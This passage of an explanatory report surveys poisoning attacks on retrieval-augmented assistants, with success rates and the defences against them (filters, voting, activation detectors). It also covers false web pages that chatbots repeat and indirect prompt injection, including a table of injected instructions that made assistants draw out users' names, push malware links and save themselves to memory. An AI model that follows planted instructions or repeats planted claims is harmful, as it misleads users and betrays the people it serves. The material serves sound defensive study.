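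The two conditions can conflict. A copy of the question gets a very high similarity score but contains no answer, while a well-written false claim may rank too low to be retrieved. The researchers therefore gave each planted text one part to get it retrieved and another to make the false claim. In the simpler version of the attack, the first part is the question itself, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the retriever.

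The table shows each part's results on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. The corpus was 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages, and each question had five planted texts.

| Planted text | Share of the top five taken by planted texts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% |
| False claim only | 48% | 69% |
| Both | 96% | 97% |

The 97% figure is for Google's PaLM 2. Seven other models gave the false answer in 88–97% of cases. With PaLM 2, the attack also succeeded on 99% of questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several articles, and on 91% from MS MARCO. Each figure is based on 100 questions. A program counted the attack as successful whenever the reply contained the false answer. When the researchers checked the replies by hand, the success rate on Natural Questions was 98% for PaLM 2 and 92% for GPT-4.

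A larger corpus of 21 million passages gave little protection, since the attack still succeeded on 95% of the same questions. Planted texts appeared in the results for only 0.3% of 1,000 unrelated questions and changed none of the answers, so a company that tests its assistant on a sample of ordinary questions would probably not notice the attack.

### Why filling the top-k matters

When a system retrieves five texts (k = 5), all five can be planted, leaving no genuine passage. Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five were planted and measured how often the attack succeeded.

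| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Retrieving more documents reduces the influence of planted ones but does not eliminate it. When the system retrieved 50 documents, an attack using five planted texts still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions.

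A single planted text may succeed about half the time, even alongside four genuine passages, because many retrieved passages don't contain the answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used a language model to check the top five passages for 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset and found that, for most questions, fewer than three were relevant. A planted text may therefore have only one or two real competitors. In the meal-allowance example, the current policy is the only document with the right figure.

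### Attacks with one document

Zhang and colleagues objected that planting five texts per question, as PoisonedRAG does, takes more effort and is easier to detect. Their attack, CorruptRAG, plants a single text that presents the right answer as outdated and the false one as current. Against four OpenAI models, it succeeded on 85–97% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset, compared with 52–69% for PoisonedRAG limited to one text. When the researchers added correct information to the retrieved content to outnumber the planted text, PoisonedRAG's success fell from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's fell only from 97% to 80%.

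CorruptRAG's attacker must know the right answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking the system for it beforehand, but an outsider can't query a company's internal assistant. This kind of text was also among the easiest for Yang and colleagues' reranker to demote, unless a language model had first rewritten it to read fluently.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented story to support the claim that an answer has changed. The planted document acknowledges the accepted answer, describes made-up events that overturned it, and lists authorities that supposedly endorse the new one. The attacker's own language model supplies the accepted answer, so the attacker doesn't need to query the target system. One such document per question succeeded in 61–91% of cases across three question sets and four small models.

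The small test collection weakens this result. For Natural Questions, it held only 115–127 genuine passages alongside 100 planted documents, one for each question, so nearly half the collection was false. On average, more than two of the five retrieved documents were planted, including some written for other questions. On MS MARCO, with 9,139 genuine passages, the success rate was 61–63%.

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) tests forgeries designed to read naturally. The attack first adjusts a genuine passage on the subject so that it will still rank well once the false claim is added. A language model then adds the claim in a matching style. With one forged document per question in a corpus of 361,000 passages, the forgery reached the top ten search results for 84.6% of questions, and the answering model gave the false answer for 57.5%. In a corpus of 21 million passages, the figures fell to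 74.2% and 41.5%. The larger corpus therefore gave more protection against this attack than against PoisonedRAG with five texts.

The attacker in Qian's work needs access to the internals of a retriever, but not necessarily the one being attacked. Documents built for one retriever reached the top ten results of five others in 64.7% of cases on average, and the attack succeeded in 39.3%.

| Attack | Texts per question | What the attacker needs besides the question | Success on Natural Questions |
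|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 5 | Nothing more | 88–97% |
| CorruptRAG | 1 | The right answer | 85–97% |
| ToxicRAG | 1 | A model that can supply the accepted answer | 86–91% |
| SilentRetrieval | 1 | The internals of a similar retriever | 48.6–57.5% |

The success rates are not directly comparable, because the corpora, models and rules for counting a success all differ. Qian's rule was strict and counted a success only if GPT-4 judged that the reply endorsed the false answer. By that rule, PoisonedRAG with one text succeeded 48.2% of the time.

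All four attacks assume that the attacker knows the question in advance, though the exact wording matters less. Rewording the question lowered PoisonedRAG's success on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%, and CorruptRAG's from 97% to 91%. An attacker who cannot guess the subject cannot target a question, but in a company many subjects, such as the meal allowance, are easy to guess.

The attacker also has to get the document into the collection. These experiments did not test that step, because the researchers inserted the documents themselves. In a small study by Qian, reviewers judged that 78% of the fluent forgeries would pass a review like Wikipedia's, but nobody tested this by submitting one.

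The models in these tests are also small or several generations old. Newer models may better resist forgeries about public facts, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in *RAGStress*, but they would have no knowledge of their own to check the forged notice against.

### Detecting unnatural text

Some planted texts contain scrambled words, which a filter can detect by their *perplexity*. This measures how improbable a language model rates a text of n tokens:

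perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

Here P is the probability the model assigns to each token wᵢ, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 30 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens.

Genuine Natural Questions passages had an average perplexity of 28.4 in Qian's measurements, and 95% of them scored below 48.6. A filter that rejected everything above 50 caught 94.2% of the texts from Joint-GCG, an attack that is not designed to keep its text fluent. It caught only 8.7% of SilentRetrieval's documents, which averaged 32.4 because that attack keeps perplexity under a limit. Lowering the threshold would mostly remove genuine passages. Even a threshold of 48.6 would reject one genuine passage in twenty, or about 134,000 in a corpus the size of PoisonedRAG's.

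The simpler version of PoisonedRAG can pass a filter for abnormal text without special effort, because an ordinary question followed by a claim written by GPT-4 is normal text. Removing exact duplicates did not help either. Each planted text was worded differently, so the attack's success rate stayed at 97%.

A language model asked to spot forgeries can flag clean texts more often than forged ones. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, such a detector caught 95% of texts containing a direct instruction but only 10% of CorruptRAG's, and it flagged 20% of clean texts. Two trained detectors did somewhat better against SilentRetrieval, catching 31.6% and 34.2% of its documents. People also found these documents hard to identify. Ten annotators with experience in language research flagged 14.7% of them as suspicious, compared with 7.3% of genuine passages, a difference that could be due to chance.

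### Answering from each document separately

A different approach accepts that some forgeries will reach the context and limits how much each can do. The system asks the model the question once for each retrieved document, so that no document can affect the answer drawn from another:

aᵢ = F(q, {dᵢ}), for i = 1, …, k

It then returns the most common answer among a₁ to aₖ. The table shows this vote for the meal allowance, with k = 5.

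| Documents retrieved | $75 | $60 | $110 | No answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four genuine passages giving $75, one forgery | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | $75 |
| Two genuine passages giving $75, three forgeries | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | $110 |
| The current policy, two copies of the 2023 policy, one forgery, one irrelevant notice | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | $60 |

The last row most closely matches the company's folders. Voting rejects the forgery, but it also rejects the only correct document, because it counts documents regardless of which is in force.

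The method does allow a guarantee. Suppose that without an attack the right answer gets n₁ votes and the next most common answer gets n₂. In the worst case, each planted document displaces one that supported the right answer and adds a vote for the rival. With m planted documents, the right answer is still certain to win if

n₁ − n₂ > 2m

If all five genuine passages give the right answer, that answer still has a majority after planted documents replace two of them. If only two passages give the right answer and the rest give no answer, a single planted document can force a tie by replacing one of those two.

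RobustRAG, a 2024 method, applies this principle in a more elaborate form. According to *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), it combines either keywords from the separate responses or the steps by which the model produces text, and is provably robust to a limited number of corrupted passages.

Qian tested a simple majority vote against SilentRetrieval. With five documents, it lowered attack success from 57.5% to 38.2% and took five times as long. With ten, it lowered success to 31.4% and took ten times as long. Adding keyword search and a reranker to the five-document vote lowered success to 25.6% and took six times as long. The strongest combination lowered it to 21.3% and took eleven times as long.

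One planted document should rarely win a majority vote against four genuine ones, so the remaining 38.2% suggests that many of the genuine passages gave no clear answer. The vote counting might also contribute. Qian's software treats two answers as the same if their cosine similarity is above 0.85, and contradictory statements scored nearly that high on average in Yadav's test, so it could count some opposing answers together.

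Voting also loses correct answers when no single document is sufficient. In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) compared three defences against PoisonedRAG, using GPT-3.5 with five planted texts among 50 retrieved documents. TrustRAG, another earlier defence, looks for groups of suspiciously similar documents. Each cell in the next table gives the share of correct answers, then the attack success rate.

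| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 76% / – | 74% / – | 82% / – |
| Attack, no defence | 33% / 67% | 13% / 87% | 32% / 64% |
| RobustRAG | 63% / 2% | 5% / 1% | 76% / 5% |
| TrustRAG | 74% / 2% | 57% / 11% | 60% / 20% |
| TRIS | 74% / 3% | 58% / 14% | 76% / 4% |

In tests by Bin Munir and colleagues, a simplified version of RobustRAG stopped nearly every attack on HotpotQA but answered only 5% of the questions correctly. Some loss of accuracy is likely when a question needs one fact from each of two articles, because neither article contains the complete answer. The size of the loss is uncertain, because accuracy was 53.3% when they repeated the test on 30 questions with the same setting. They could not explain the discrepancy. A better setting gave 66.7% accuracy, with an attack success rate of 3.3%. The method needed 31–36 calls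 to the language model per question.

### Layered filters

TRIS tries to remove planted texts before the model answers, using three checks:

1. A second embedding model sorts the retrieved documents into three groups by similarity, and the software keeps only the largest group.
2. The software compares the opening of each document with the question, and discards the document if the two share too many words.
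3. A language model answers the question without documents, then rejects any document that strongly contradicts that answer without evidence of a genuine update.

The default uses the first two checks, which add about 12 milliseconds, and runs the third only when they disagree. On Natural Questions, this setup lowered attack success from 67% to 3%, but the second check alone lowered it to 4%. Most of the protection came from detecting that the attacker had copied the question. A legitimate FAQ page that repeats the question as its heading could fail the same check.

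When the attacker reworded the question, the second check caught almost nothing. Attacks succeeded 45% of the time without a defence, 32% with the first two checks, and 15% with all three. The third check also raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but it added 16–19 seconds per question. Against planted texts tuned to the retriever's internals, the best combinations still let 27.8% of attacks through.

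The grouping step removes many genuine documents. In the test with reworded questions, it discarded about 17 of the 50 retrieved documents. Only about 2.5 of the five planted documents were among them. The other 14 or 15 were genuine, nearly a third of the genuine documents retrieved. The step may discard a correct document because it differs from the majority. It also needs a fairly large set of documents. With only five retrieved (k = 5), attack success with TRIS was 85–93%.

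The third check has a different weakness, which is that it keeps documents that show evidence of an update. ToxicRAG's documents consist largely of invented evidence of that kind, though Bin Munir and colleagues did not test the check against them. On ten questions about events after the model's training, the check produced no verdicts. It discarded none of the 50 genuine documents, but it would presumably be just as inactive on questions about a company's meal allowance.

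Wei and colleagues point out that grouping works best when all the planted texts come from one method and resemble each other. Their mixed-poisoning test creates each planted text for a question with one of three methods, chosen at random. Their defence, ShieldRAG, discards documents that share unusually few or many words with the question and gets a candidate answer from each remaining document. It then rewrites the question around each candidate and searches again, excluding the documents that produced the candidates. The model extracts the supported claims from the new documents and weighs them together with its own knowledge.

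Wei and colleagues describe the result as competitive with other defences against both single and mixed attacks. With k = 5, the procedure can take 13 model calls: five to generate candidate answers, five to rewrite questions, and three to extract evidence, state the model's own knowledge and write the answer. The researchers acknowledge that the second search can return more forgeries because it covers the same corpus.

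The exclusion rule could also harm a company with well-kept files. If the current policy is the only document that gives $75, the candidate answer comes from that policy, and the rule then excludes it from the second search. The model would have to answer from other documents and its own knowledge, which doesn't include the allowance. A developer could exempt documents that come from a verified source, but would need reliable records of where each document came from.

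### Reading the model's activations

Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, check the model's internal state as it answers instead of inspecting the documents. They collected activations at the last token of the input, across all layers, both when the model had accurate documents and answered correctly and when it had planted documents and gave the attacker's answer. They then trained a small neural network to place activations from the same situation close together and those from different situations far apart. The software gives each new answer the label of the nearest example.

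Across five open models and three question sets, the detector caught 97.0–99.9% of poisoned answers. It wrongly flagged 0.1–7.0% of correct answers, mostly around 1–2%. With other retrievers, it wrongly flagged up to 7.5%. It remained accurate when only one of the five retrieved texts was planted. Each check took about 0.002 seconds, far less than any method that calls a language model again.

False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is poisoned, and the detector catches 98% of poisoned answers but also flags 1% of correct ones. Of 100,000 answers, it would flag 98 of the 100 poisoned ones and 999 of the 99,900 correct ones, so only about 9% of its warnings would be genuine. That may be acceptable if a warning leads to a second search or a note to the user, but not if the warning blocks the answer.

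The method requires access to the model's activations, so a company that uses a commercial model needs the provider to run the detector. The largest model tested has 13 billion parameters. The test questions were about public facts, so the detector might partly respond to conflict between the documents and the model's knowledge. If so, it could work less well on questions about a company's internal rules. A warning also does not give the right answer or identify the false document.

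### Tracing an answer to a document

*Traceback* methods try to find the planted document after somebody reports a wrong answer. Lu and colleagues name two, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin. Zou and colleagues note that checking the retrieved texts by hand after each error is slow, and that many errors have causes other than poisoning.

One basic way to automate the check is to remove a document from the context and measure how much less probable the answer becomes:

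influence(d) = p(y | q, C) − p(y | q, C without d)

Here C is the set of retrieved documents and y is the wrong answer. If the forged notice is the only source for $110, removing it should make that answer much less probable. Testing five documents this way takes six measurements, one with the full set and five with a different document removed each time.

The calculation can miss a group of forgeries. If three planted notices all give $110, removing any one leaves two others supporting the answer, so each seems to have little influence. Testing every combination of five documents solves this but takes 32 measurements, and the number doubles with each additional document. Answering from each document separately takes fewer measurements and would show that all three notices lead to $110.

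Either method finds the documents that led to an answer, whether or not they are false. The same test on a reply of $75 would point to the current policy, so somebody still has to decide which document is wrong. The system must also have kept a record of what it retrieved, since the attacker may have deleted the notice before anyone investigates. If the company logs who adds each file, the investigator can look for other documents from the same account, including forgeries about questions nobody has asked yet.

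## False and self-promoting pages on the open web

In the poisoning experiments, the researchers inserted the false documents themselves. On the open web, an author only has to publish a page and wait for search engines to find it. Chatbots with web search and the AI summaries shown above search results can then use it.

For *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten chatbots why Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. He had not banned it, and the app had never been available in Ukraine. Six of the chatbots presented the ban as fact, in many cases citing a group of pro-Kremlin sites called the Pravda network.

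These answers probably had four causes. Reputable outlets had little reason to write about a ban that never happened, so there were few good sources on the question. The Pravda network had articles about the supposed ban, with headlines that closely matched the question. Search engines ranked those articles as relevant, and the models restated them in the same confident tone they use for established facts.

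A *data void* is a topic with few reputable sources, where poor ones dominate the search results. Breaking news creates data voids because false claims often spread before reporters have checked them.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The network had about 150 sites in early 2025 and published at least 3.6 million articles in 2024, mostly copied from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. Few people read them, and one of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard and the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, inferred that the network was writing for AI systems. They call this "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with claims so that the claims enter models' training data or search results.

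NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims. It asked about each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from somebody trying to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in about a third of the answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed the grooming explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025). They put 13 questions to four chatbots, asking each question four times in each of two countries.

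| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Different prompts | 45 | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported the false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The two audits differ much more on how often chatbots repeated Pravda's claims than on how often they linked to it. Part of the larger gap comes from scoring, because NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it added a caution, while the other team counted only answers that confirmed the claim. In addition, a third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated people seeking misinformation, and some of these prompts included instructions to get around the chatbots' safeguards. Such prompts test how easily people can misuse a chatbot, but NewsGuard's 34% figure combines them with ordinary questions.

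Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming worked, Pravda links would appear in answers to all kinds of questions. They found 34 answers with such links, almost all from Copilot. All 34 were responses to the ten narrow questions, five of which were borrowed from NewsGuard, and none were responses to the three questions about widely debunked claims. They conclude that chatbots cite Pravda where better sources are missing.

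This is good evidence of where Pravda's pages surface, but weaker evidence of the network's aims. Mass publishing would produce the same pattern if it worked only in data voids. The researchers acknowledge that a campaign could target such gaps, but think this unlikely here because the network copies material in bulk, whether or not Western media cover the subject. But at roughly 20,000 articles every two days, it could fill many gaps without targeting any of them. Neither audit shows whether the articles changed what models learn in training.

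### How the questions affect the rates

NewsGuard's results vary widely between audits, and because each audit tests new claims, they cannot show whether chatbots improved. The fail rate, which counts false answers and non-answers together, was 40% in June 2025 and 25% in July, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). False answers alone reached 35% in August. They were just over 28% in January 2026, in a test of only ten claims on 11 chatbots.

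Small samples add to the problem. *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chatbot Claude repeated pro-Kremlin claims in 3 of 20 answers (15%) to typical users. Even if the 20 questions were a random sample, this result would be compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 38%. The questions were also not independent, because they covered ten claims, each asked in two ways. Claude had repeated the least false information of any chatbot in the seven previous audits.

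*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) is the most recent comparison and covers the products people used in July 2026. NPR, the US broadcaster, and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, wrote one neutral and one leading question about each, and put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time.

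NPR also counted complete failures, in which nothing challenged the falsehood. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search results, and the AI summaries above those results failed most often. Google's summaries corrected most of the false stories, but Bing's did not. All the questions were in English and about known propaganda, so the results don't measure error rates in everyday use. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links.

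### Publishing an invented claim

In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He told Scientific American that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. He also invented traffic police famous for hula-hooping, and Google's AI summary named them when his interviewer searched for the subject.

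Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that practically nobody had searched for hot-dog-eating journalists before, so Germain's page had no competition. Katie Notopoulos, a journalist at Business Insider, then published an article that ranked herself first, but it didn't displace him. Germain thinks this was mainly because other pages were repeating his claim by then, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false.

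In a more serious test in early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania. They described it in two blog posts and two papers on a site for unreviewed research. At least one of the papers stated that it was entirely made up. By April, Copilot and Gemini were describing the condition as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Some answers were to questions about discoloured eyelids that did not name the condition. Some scientists also cited the fake papers.

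For *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025), who works for the marketing-software company Ahrefs, invented a paperweight brand and spread three conflicting stories about it. He concluded that models favour the most detailed story, even if it is false. The evidence for this is weak because the brand had no real history, so the models had no true account to choose. Many of the questions were also leading, such as one listed by Search Engine Journal about whether a lawsuit was still going on. Before the false stories appeared, two ChatGPT models answered 53 or 54 of the 56 questions correctly, PPC Land reports. Claude received a perfect score for scepticism, although it had not read the brand's website.

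Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) designed a stricter test in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. They put distinctive names, phrases or figures into their posts so they could trace any that appeared in an answer. When they posted about an invented concept that was new to the web, 8 of 10 AI search services cited their posts within seven days. In the strongest case, the planted details appeared in 65.7% of later answers.

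Where the team published its articles mattered more than how many it published. The team first recorded 17,211 citations to learn which sites each service cites most often. On one service, 20 sites received 70.8% of all citations. Of 22 publishing platforms linked to frequently cited sites, 15 let new users open an account and post fairly easily. On subjects with little competition, articles on frequently cited platforms appeared in answers sooner than matched articles elsewhere. Forty posts on a self-hosted blog received no citations in a week. Germain's personal site did much better, perhaps because he was already a known journalist.

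All these tests used subjects with almost no competing information. They show that one author can fill such a data void, but not that one could overturn a well-documented fact, and Liu and colleagues make no such claim.

### Pages written to be recommended

Companies use the same weakness to sell products. *Generative engine optimisation*, or GEO, means writing and placing content so that AI systems will cite or recommend it. Much of this is ordinary marketing, such as a clear product page. A common abuse is a company blog post that ranks the "best" products in a category and puts the company's own first. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT used such posts for about 44% of questions asking for the best of something. He also found health answers based on a fake study that a company had posted online.

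Liu and colleagues bought a generative engine optimization (GEO) service to test whether it worked. For $14, the seller published 13 posts about an invented research topic within 28 minutes. Within an hour, one AI search service cited a post and repeated details that its answers had not included before the purchase. This was a single purchase on a topic with no competition, so it does not show how often such services succeed.

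Another reason product questions are easy targets is that reputable sources rarely settle questions such as which accounting software is best, and the companies with the most to gain write many of the pages about them. An employee who asks a model for a good hotel for her business trip may get an answer taken from a hotel's own marketing, which describes the rooms accurately but ranks the hotel unreliably.

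### Why a citation is not enough

Two questions about an answer are easy to confuse: whether it is true, and whether the cited page supports it.

| | The cited page supports the claim | The cited page does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| True claim | The reader can confirm it | The answer is right, but the link does not confirm it |
| False claim | Germain's hot-dog title, cited to his own page | A false death toll, cited to an article with a different figure |

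Marchl and colleagues found that Claude wrongly confirmed a claim that 450 Ukrainians a month were dying while trying to cross a border river. Claude linked to a Pravda site that supported the claim and to an article from the Russian state outlet RT that did not. RT had reported 45 deaths in total, which was accurate at the time.

The startup Oumi tested Google's AI summaries, called AI Overviews, for The New York Times. It ran 4,326 searches from a standard set of factual questions and checked whether the answers were correct and whether their links supported them. The Decoder reports that 85% of the answers were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google introduced a newer model. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that their links did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%, according to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*. The share of all answers that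 were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% to 40%. A Google spokesperson said the study "has serious holes", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews*.

The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) reports Oumi's estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year, and a 9% error rate would mean about 51 million wrong answers an hour. But this assumes that every search produces an AI Overview. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found AI Overviews on only 13.7% of 55,393 trending searches, which would lower the estimate to about 7 million an hour. That figure is also rough, because trending searches and test questions don't represent what people usually ask.

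Xu and colleagues also split the Overviews they collected in March and April 2026 into 98,020 claims and compared each with its cited pages. The pages did not support 11.0% of them. About 4% of all claims conflicted with the cited text, and 7% did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve. Oumi had found a third of claims unsupported, but it used different searches and a different checking method. Google told NPR that Overviews sometimes combine several pages and run extra searches beyond the user's question.

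The cited sites were on average more credible than the ordinary results on the same page. But a site's credibility had little to do with whether its page supported the claim, so better sources alone would not correct the citations. Readers may not check the citations. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%.

### Errors without a false page

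A model can also give a false answer that appears on no page. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes how Perplexity and the Arc search engine, when asked about the nonexistent "Jevin's theory of social echoes", made up an explanation and references. When an Overview contradicts the page it cites, the model has also introduced the error, unless the claim came from another source.

A researcher can separate the two kinds of error by asking the same question before and after publishing the false page, as Liu's team did, or by comparing answers with web search on and off. The Pravda audits did neither. Alyukov and colleagues think invention is unlikely to explain their results, because several chatbots gave the same false answer and none made up web addresses, but they could not rule it out. The bixonimania answers are also ambiguous, since the models could have found the papers through search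 or learned of them in training.

Removing a false page from search results helps if the model relied on that page, but not if the model invented the theory itself.

### Removing and ranking sources

In May 2026 Google updated its spam rules to explicitly mention attempts to manipulate AI answers. Sites that break the rules can rank lower or disappear from the results, Gizmodo reports. Google described the new wording as a clarification of rules it already enforced, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. Microsoft's search engine no longer shows an AI summary for the failed questions that NPR sent it. This fixes those answers but may not help with new false stories.

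Blocking known sites has a similar limit. Copilot stopped citing Pravda's websites in March 2025 but then began citing the network's social media posts instead, according to The Decoder. By 2026 the network had nearly 300 active sites. A system that counted each site as an independent source would treat a claim repeated across them as widely confirmed.

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) recommends that AI search companies rely more on popular and reputable sources. It also found that sites that block the program Google uses to collect pages for its AI products are cited less in AI answers than in ordinary results. If reputable publishers block it to protect their income, the remaining sources may be worse.

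Links are an imperfect sign of reputation too. Marc Faddoul, director of the nonprofit AI Forensics, told NewsGuard that articles exposing the Pravda network may raise its sites in search rankings by linking to them. Germain's BBC article may have helped his false title in the same way. Fact-checks can still help, because they give the model an accurate page to find. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

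Any list of trusted sources also reflects the judgement of whoever compiled it. A preference for large English-language outlets would favour established publishers over local ones, and could exclude the only accurate report. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, recalled a conspiracy theory whose only rebuttal was in Turkish, and said a chatbot had found and summarised that rebuttal. In countries where the state controls the press, ranking by popularity could favour propaganda.

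### Declining to answer

When a chatbot finds few good sources, it can decline to answer, but audits may count that as a failure. In August 2024, the chatbots that NewsGuard tested gave false answers 18% of the time, no answer 31% of the time and correct answers 51% of the time. A year later they answered every question, 35% of them falsely and 65% correctly. NewsGuard presented this as a near doubling of false information, although correct answers had also become more common.

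Which year was better depends on the cost of an error. Suppose again that a correct answer is worth 1, no answer is worth 0, and a wrong answer costs w. The average scores are then

2024: 0.51 − 0.18w

2025: 0.65 − 0.35w

The 2025 chatbots score higher only if w, the harm of a false answer relative to the benefit of a correct one, is below about 0.82. A user who thinks a false answer does at least as much harm as a correct one does good would therefore prefer the earlier behaviour. The exact threshold is uncertain because the two audits used different claims.

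A strict rule against answering from a single source would block many true answers. For example, a small restaurant's opening hours may appear only on its own website. The owner has little reason to lie about the hours but does have a reason to call the restaurant the best in town. A more useful response could give the hours and attribute the praise to the owner. Where a response places its caveats also matters. When NPR asked about a report that a French magazine had never published, Meta's chatbot presented the report as real and did not mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph of its answer.

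## Hidden instructions in retrieved content

A false web page does harm when a model repeats its claim, while the hidden instruction in the meal-allowance email does harm if the assistant obeys it. A prompt injection is direct when the user writes the hostile text, and indirect when someone else writes it and it reaches the assistant in a document.

### One sequence of text

The developer's instructions, the employee's question and the retrieved documents reach the model as one sequence of tokens, from which it calculates how probable each possible next token is:

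P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁, w₂, …, wₙ)

The tokens w₁ to wₙ are the whole sequence. The formula has no separate input for who wrote each token or whether the developer meant it as an instruction or as material to read.

Developers' software marks the boundaries with role markers, which are special tokens that label the text after them as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. Training includes many examples in which the right reply follows the user's instructions and uses the document only as information. The model learns this the way it learns grammar or facts, as a tendency that makes some replies more probable than others. The software can keep genuine markers out of a document, but an ordinary sentence in the document can still influence the reply as a command would, because every token in the sequence can affect the calculation.

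### The comparison with databases

Web developers had a similar problem with databases and largely solved it. Programs send commands to databases in a language called SQL. Suppose the company's expense system looks up claims by name and builds each command by pasting whatever a person types into a template. In an attack called SQL injection, somebody could type text that ends the name early and adds a second command, such as one that deletes records.

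The remedy is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with an empty slot, and sends the name separately. The database treats whatever arrives in the slot as a name to look for, even if it reads like a command.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Inside a model, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can label documents as data, try to detect attacks, or train models to prioritise genuine instructions. David C argues that all three try to add a distinction the technology lacks, so they make injection harder without ruling it out.

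Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" if an outsider can trick it into misusing its privileges. They can usually fix such a program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what a successful injection can do.

This is a forecast about current models, and it doesn't rule out a future model with a firm boundary. It also covers only the model itself, and the surrounding software can still refuse to run a tool call, whatever text led to the request. But the history of SQL injection is discouraging. The attack dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, because many websites went live before their developers had protected them. David C expects a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most of their software with as little preparation.

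### The first demonstrations

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection and tried it on working products, including Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. They also built mock assistants on OpenAI's models, with tools for searching, opening web pages, handling email and saving notes. They sorted the possible harms into six kinds.

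| Harm | What the injected text made the system do | Where the team showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of information | Draw out the user's real name in conversation and put it into a link | Bing Chat, mock assistant |
| Fraud | Announce a gift card and ask the user to verify an account to claim it | Bing Chat |
| Malware | Recommend a harmful link; email the injected text to the user's contacts | Bing Chat; mock assistant |
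| Intrusion | Fetch new orders from the attacker's server; save the injection to memory, where it took effect again in a later session | Mock assistant |
| Manipulated content | Deny that Albert Einstein won a Nobel Prize; leave a newspaper out of the answers | Bing Chat |
| Loss of service | Carry out slow background tasks until the chat timed out | Bing Chat |

The attacks took little skill. To steal a user's name, the researchers gave Bing Chat only a goal in the injected text, which was to persuade the user to reveal it without raising suspicion. When the tester mentioned being a journalist, the chatbot asked whether they wrote under a pen name or their real name. Many of the injected texts worked on the first attempt, and the researchers left the spelling mistakes in to show this.

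The study showed that these attacks were possible on the systems of 2023, but it gives no success rates. The researchers tested Bing Chat on pages stored on their own computers and opened in a browser, because they did not want to plant hostile text where real users might retrieve it. They gave the mock assistants prepared content. In GitHub Copilot, the injections worked in small examples but lost much of their effect inside larger programs.

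### Why care by the user does not help

The employee's question about meals is harmless, so checks on what users type don't protect her, and she may never see the email that affects the reply. Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user entered a known attack, but Greshake and colleagues found that it followed instructions of that kind when they came from a web page.

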